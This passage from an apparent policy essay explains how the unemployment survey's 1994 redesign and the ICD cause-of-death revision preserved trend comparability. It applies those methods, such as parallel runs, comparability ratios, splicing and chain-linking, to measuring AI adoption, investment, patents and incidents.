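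Keeping a definition's wording fixed doesn't keep statistics comparable, because people change what they mean by the words. Americans once understood a "layoff" as a spell without work that would end when business picked up. By the late 1980s most of them used the word for permanent job loss, while the government's unemployment survey still relied on the old meaning. The statisticians who ran that survey, and those who classify causes of death, had to change their definitions. They preserved their trends by applying the old and new versions side by side and measuring the difference.

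### The unemployment survey of 1994

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. In January 1994, after eight years of work, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau introduced a new questionnaire, which interviewers filled in on laptops. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) describes the parallel run. From July 1992 to December 1993, interviewers put the new questions to a separate sample of 12,000 households a month, while the main survey of 60,000 kept the old ones. The unemployment rate was about half a percentage point higher in the smaller sample, so the agencies expected the official rate to rise by that much.

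In January 1994 the two samples swapped questionnaires. If the new questions had caused the gap in unemployment rates, the smaller sample's rate should have fallen below the main survey's once it was answering the old questions. Its rate stayed higher until the test ended in May, so something about the smaller sample itself must have raised it.

The swap made it possible to separate the two causes. If *n* is the effect of the new questions and *p* is the effect of being in the parallel sample, then

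gap before the swap = *p* + *n*

gap after the swap = *p* − *n*

Half the sum of the gaps is *p*, and half their difference is *n*. Polivka and Miller fitted a fuller version of this model to 20 months of data and estimated *p* at 0.41 points and *n* at 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who had trusted the first test would have adjusted the 1993 unemployment rate from 6.8% to 7.3%, when 6.9% was about right. Supervisors suggested that the difference may have arisen because interviewers on the smaller survey had fewer households each, and so more time to pursue people who didn't reply at first.

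The overall effect was small, but the effects on some groups were large. The new questions raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 or over by about 69%, probably because interviewers now asked retired people directly whether they wanted a job. The population figures used to weight the answers also changed that month, according to *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb. Polivka and Miller used the same population weights throughout so that this change would not affect their estimates.

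### Coding the same deaths twice

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the list of codes that countries use to record causes of death. Experts have revised it roughly every ten years since 1900. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths in 1999. To measure the break, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1.85 million death certificates from 1996, which already had codes from the ninth revision, and coded them again under the tenth. For each cause they calculated

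comparability ratio = deaths under the tenth revision ÷ deaths under the ninth

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Coders more often choose the illness that led to the pneumonia |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Deaths moved in and out in almost equal numbers |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.19 | Coders choose it over pneumonia, and it now includes septic shock |
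| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | "Alzheimer's-type dementia" now counts as Alzheimer's |

An analyst can multiply the 1998 figure for pneumonia deaths by 0.70 and compare the result with the 1999 figure. Without this adjustment, a change in the coding rules would look like a 30% fall in deaths.

The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that a national ratio may not suit a particular age group, race or sex. Ratios can also go out of date quickly. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths that the ninth revision classed as Alzheimer's rose from 21,397 to 22,725. Deaths from "presenile dementia", most of which the tenth revision moved to Alzheimer's, rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Dividing the combined deaths by the Alzheimer's deaths alone gives a ratio of about 1.56 for 1996 and 1.69 for 1998. Anderson and colleagues thought it might be 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999.

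Doctors who fill in death certificates don't have to know the classification. They write down the diseases in words, and coders and software classify them afterwards. Because the original descriptions are kept, researchers can reclassify old deaths when the rules change. If a survey records only a yes or no to "do you use AI?", its answers can't be reclassified when the definition of AI changes.

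### Joining the two Census series

No such overlap exists for the BTOS question that the Census Bureau widened in November 2025. Goldschlag puts adoption under the old question at 4.6% in early 2024 and 10% in September 2025. The first reading under the new question was about 17%. An analyst who wants to estimate what the new question would have shown in early 2024 can splice the two series, adjusting one so that they can be read together. This can be done by multiplying the old figures by 17 ÷ 10 or by adding seven points to them.

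| Series | Early 2024 | Autumn 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question | 4.6% | 10% | 117% |
| New question, by ratio | 7.8% | 17% | 117% |
| New question, by adding the gap | 11.6% | 17% | 47% |

Multiplying the older figures by the ratio shows adoption more than doubling, while adding the gap to them shows it growing by less than half. Both methods attribute the whole jump to the change in wording, though a little of it was real growth. The ratio assumes that for every ten firms using AI in production, seven more always used it only elsewhere. Adding the gap assumes that 7% of all firms always used AI only elsewhere, which can't be right for the distant past because it would put adoption at 7% before any firm used AI in production.

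Polivka and Miller recommend ratios for comparisons over long periods because a ratio allows for changes in a series' level, which favours 8%. The differences between sectors favour adding the gap instead. In September 2025 manufacturers reported 4.7% under the old question, almost the same as all firms in early 2024, and 12.2% under the new one. Multiplying by the ratio would have given 8.0%, and adding the gap 11.7%. But manufacturers have an unusual amount of office work that the old question left out, and their managers had more AI tools for it in 2025 than managers had in early 2024. The ratio may have been changing throughout the period, as with Alzheimer's disease.

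The published figures can't show whether the ratio or the gap between the two questions' results stays constant, because both methods fit the single point where the questions overlap. Choosing between them would require answers to both questions at a second level of adoption. The new question gave 24.6% in early October 2026. The old question would have given about 14.5% that month if the ratio still held, and about 17.6% if the gap still held. Asking half of one BTOS panel the old question would have been enough to tell these apart. The result would show only how the two questions compared after 2025, so applying it to 2024 would still be an assumption, but a much better supported one.

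The Census Bureau came close to asking the same businesses both its old AI question and a wider set. Its plan for testing an AI supplement left the core question unchanged and put the wider questions in the supplement. If the bureau had kept that design when the supplement went out, about 117,000 businesses would have answered both on the same form. Instead, it introduced a new core question on the day the supplement began.

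A partial repair may still be possible. The supplement form that Goldschlag reproduces lists "production of goods" and "provision of services" as separate business functions. Researchers with access to the individual answers could compare the number of firms that ticked either with the number that ticked anything. The result would be approximate because the supplement covered the past six months, while the core question covered the past two weeks.

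### Adoption: a core list and a dated list

To stay comparable over time, a survey could ask about specific techniques instead of "AI" and briefly describe what each does. A core list might contain software that writes text or code on request, software that makes images or sound, software that recognises speech or objects in pictures, and software that learns from past data to make predictions. The wording of these items would never change. New techniques would go in a second list, labelled with its year. For each item, respondents would tick the business functions where they use it and give the number of days anyone used it in the past two weeks.

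If the agency records how many days each firm used AI, it does not need to set a permanent threshold for adoption. It could count any firm with at least one day of use, while a researcher interested in routine use could count only firms with eight or more.

Because firms answer item by item, each new list would also give the adoption rate on the old one, so no separate parallel run would be needed. Suppose that 20% of firms use at least one item on the 2027 list in 2027, and 24% do in 2028. The agency adds an item in 2028, which raises that year's figure to 27%, and the longer list gives 30% in 2029. Adoption then grew by 20% from 2027 to 2028 on the old list and by 11% from 2028 to 2029 on the new one. Together these give growth of 33% over the two years (1.20 × 1.11), whereas comparing 20% with 30% directly would give 50%.

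This method, called chain-linking, misses the early growth of any technology that spreads quickly before it is added to the list, so the agency would need to update the second list every year. A longer list may also remind respondents of other software they use. The agency could check for this by giving half of a panel the old list.

### Investment: the AI part and the whole

For investment, a database could record the full amount of each deal and whether AI was the company's main product on the day of the deal. If it wasn't, the database could also record how much of the money was for AI. It would then publish separate columns for money raised by AI companies, money other companies raised for AI, and money those other companies raised for everything else. In the earlier example of nine AI start-ups and a payments company that raised $1 billion, the first column would show $900 million. If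 the payments company planned to spend half its money on AI, the second and third columns would each show $500 million. Readers who want a broad total could add the columns, and nobody would have to count the payments company's deal as all AI or none.

Many companies will not say how they plan to divide the money. Their deals should go in a column marked "not known", because an analyst's guess would bring back the problem the columns are meant to solve. Mergers would have their own columns.

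The database should also save each company's description from the day of the deal. Analysts could then apply a later definition to old deals, as Anderson and colleagues did with death certificates, without counting a company that turned to AI in 2024 as an AI company in 2014.

### Patents: error rates for each period

Patent statistics are the easiest of the four to correct because patent offices keep the full text of patents. Researchers can apply any new method to every year on record. Whenever a list like the OECD's is updated, they could recount all years and publish the new counts beside the old ones.

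A fresh count still needs error rates for each year. Suppose a method labels 10,000 patents as AI in 2015 and 40,000 in 2024, with a precision of 0.8 in both years. Its recall is 0.5 in 2015, because inventors then used terms missing from the list, and 0.8 in 2024. By the formula in the first section, the true number is 16,000 in 2015 and 40,000 in 2024. AI patents grew 2.5-fold, while the labelled count grew fourfold.

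People would have to check a sample of patents from each period against a written rule. Precision, the share of labelled patents that are really AI, is easy to measure. If a method's precision is 80%, checking 500 of the patents it labels estimates that figure to within about 3.5 percentage points. Recall, the share of AI patents that the method labels, takes more work because the missed patents are scattered among many more that have nothing to do with AI. If 1% of unlabelled patents were really AI, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. Checkers can find more by concentrating on patents that one method labels and another doesn't.

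Patent statistics should include at least two counts side by side, one for inventions in AI itself and one for inventions that apply it, with the rule and error rates for each. Readers could then tell whether a method is broad or careless.

### Incidents: a floor, a grouping rule and dated copies

An incident count needs a severity threshold that two editors would apply in the same way. "Serious harm" doesn't meet that standard, as the low agreement between MIT's reviewers suggests. Events that are already recorded for other purposes would work better, such as a death, a hospital admission, an arrest, or a financial loss above a set amount, adjusted for inflation. Editors would still record lesser events but leave them out of the headline count, so that a surge in reports of minor deepfakes would not raise it.

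A grouping rule might count harms that share a system, operator and cause as one event, however many articles describe them and however long the lawsuits take. The database would publish the number of people harmed next to the number of events. Two hundred people misidentified at one checkpoint would appear as one event with 200 people harmed.

The remaining problem is that data for recent years are always incomplete. AIID's editors could save a dated copy of the database every month and compare years at the same age, for example by using each year's total twelve months after the year ended. If today's editors also judged old submissions again, they could calculate a comparability ratio like the one for deaths. For example, if the 2026 editors accepted 60% of a sample from which the 2021 editors had accepted 50%, the ratio would be 1.2.

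### Measures that avoid the label

An agency could track AI without asking anyone to judge whether something is AI. It could measure what businesses spend on named services such as ChatGPT or Claude, how many tokens AI companies process, or how much computing power the industry has.

Spending is the simplest measure to understand, because a firm can check its accounts to see how much it paid OpenAI last year. But spending depends on price as well as use. If the price per token halves and a firm uses 50% more tokens, its bill falls from $1,000 to $750 even though its use has grown. Spending on an AI assistant would also disappear from the figures if a software company stopped charging for it separately and included it in the ordinary subscription.

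The Census Bureau's planned question on AI expenses, in its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, would at least cover a representative sample, which Ramp's customers are not. But the results will come slowly. Goldschlag notes that in mid-2026 the survey's newest published data were for 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the bureau in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* that reliable data were badly needed, because businesses were buying AI on a large scale while the evidence that it made them more productive remained inconclusive.

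Token counts follow use more closely. Goldschlag describes a proposal by Joshua New and colleagues that is similar to the index Makridis and Brynjolfsson want. It would convert AI companies' usage records to a common scale and link them to industry codes. Goldschlag doubts that the companies could make the link alone, because industry codes belong to individual sites. A supermarket chain has shops, warehouses and a head office with different codes, but the AI company may see only one customer. Statistical agencies hold the codes for each site, which is another reason for the data sharing he recommends. Newer models use more tokens, which would still inflate the count.

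Computing power is the measure that depends least on what people call AI. It is useful for tracking how fast developers are building, and lawmakers already use it to set thresholds for the largest models. It is a poor guide to adoption, because a developer can double its computing power to serve the same customers with a larger model.

For all three measures, someone still has to decide which services to list, which companies' tokens to count and which chips are AI chips. Unlike a survey respondent's private idea of AI, these decisions can be published, dated and applied again to earlier years if the records survive. Private records may not. Goldschlag warns that a company may decide at any time that publishing its figures is no longer profitable.

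### What reformers propose

The Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, published Goldschlag's eleven recommendations in 2026. The first is closest to the adoption design above. He wants the Annual Business Survey to include a consistent core of AI questions every year, with others added as needs change, and the BTOS to run its AI supplement annually. He also wants AI questions added to the CPS and to the government's monthly survey of job openings, hires and layoffs. Large AI companies, he recommends, should use a standard method to convert conversations with their models into statistics about work tasks.

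Several of the other recommendations, such as adding workers' occupations to payroll records, concern AI's effects on jobs. They would help economists, but they would not make counts of AI users more comparable over time. Goldschlag wants the Census Bureau to expand a method that finds new AI businesses by searching tax-number applications. This would add to the problem because founders write those applications, so the count would rise whenever the AI label became more fashionable.

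None of the eleven proposes running old and new questions in parallel. Goldschlag accepts that questions will need periodic updates, and he praises the BTOS for changing its content quickly. Yearly questions without overlap would give the agencies more data, but trends would still break at each update.

Politicians want better figures too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress would combine the main statistical agencies' work in an AI Workforce Research Hub. A bipartisan group of senators has asked the agencies to find out how many hires and layoffs result directly from businesses' use of AI. Goldschlag thinks firms can answer such questions for now but will find them harder as AI becomes difficult to separate from the other changes they make.

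The St. Louis Fed economists hope that the American and European surveys will gradually converge, though they admit this is "easier said than done". Yotzov and colleagues showed that common questions are possible by asking nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their use of AI. But their survey was new, so it had little past data to stay comparable with. If the Census Bureau adopted Eurostat's list, or Eurostat adopted the bureau's question, the agency that switched would break its series.

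It would be less painful for the bureau to add Eurostat's items to its yearly supplement and keep its own core question. Both series would continue, and economists would have a measured link between them. Economists would no longer need to borrow a ratio from other countries, as the St. Louis Fed did when it predicted twice the adoption that the new American question found. Statistical agencies could also agree on a common list with a fixed timetable for revisions, as health agencies have done for causes of death. Ten years between revisions would be far too long for AI, but a published date would let every country plan its overlap between the old and new lists.

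### Cost, hidden software and gaming

Parallel runs can be expensive. A national commission recommended changes to the CPS in the 1970s, and the agencies tested several of them in the 1980s. Polivka and Miller report that the agencies couldn't introduce the changes because they couldn't afford a sample large enough to measure the effect. But the CPS relied on interviewers, while the BTOS uses a form that the Census Bureau estimates takes about nine minutes. Giving half of a panel the old question would require no additional respondents. It would also avoid the fault in the CPS test, because both halves would belong to the same sample and go through the same procedures.

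Figures for small groups would be less precise during the test, which matters because the bureau already withholds about 28% of its state-level figures to protect confidentiality. The bureau could reduce this loss of precision by publishing only national results from the test.

Even an imperfect overlap is useful. Software could not code about a fifth of the 1996 death certificates. Before publishing, Anderson and colleagues had people code only 13,703 of the more than 450,000 certificates the software had rejected. They left out the ratios they considered unreliable and marked the rest as preliminary.

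A harder objection is that respondents often can't tell what their software contains. Naming specific techniques helps with a chatbot, which people know they are using, but does little for machine learning inside a payroll program. A survey could follow the example of the death certificate by asking a small sample of firms to name the software they use and leaving statisticians, with help from vendors, to decide which products contain AI. If the definition changed, the statisticians could reclassify the products without asking the firms again. The survey would take respondents longer, and vendors could still give misleading answers. But statisticians would have to check only a few thousand products, whereas the present method relies on more than a million businesses knowing what their software contains.

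The last objection is that people can game a fixed public rule because they know exactly how to get the classification they want. If employers must audit a hiring tool once its score outweighs every other criterion, some will set its weight just below that point. If employers reported the weight itself, rather than only whether it exceeded the limit, an auditor could look for a suspicious cluster just under the limit, and a researcher could recount the tools using a different limit.

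Gaming matters less in surveys such as the BTOS, where businesses neither gain nor lose by their answers. Investment databases and government registers need checks on a random sample of their entries, whatever definition they use. For example, the staff of an investment database could contact some companies two years after a deal and compare what they spent on AI with what they had said they would spend.
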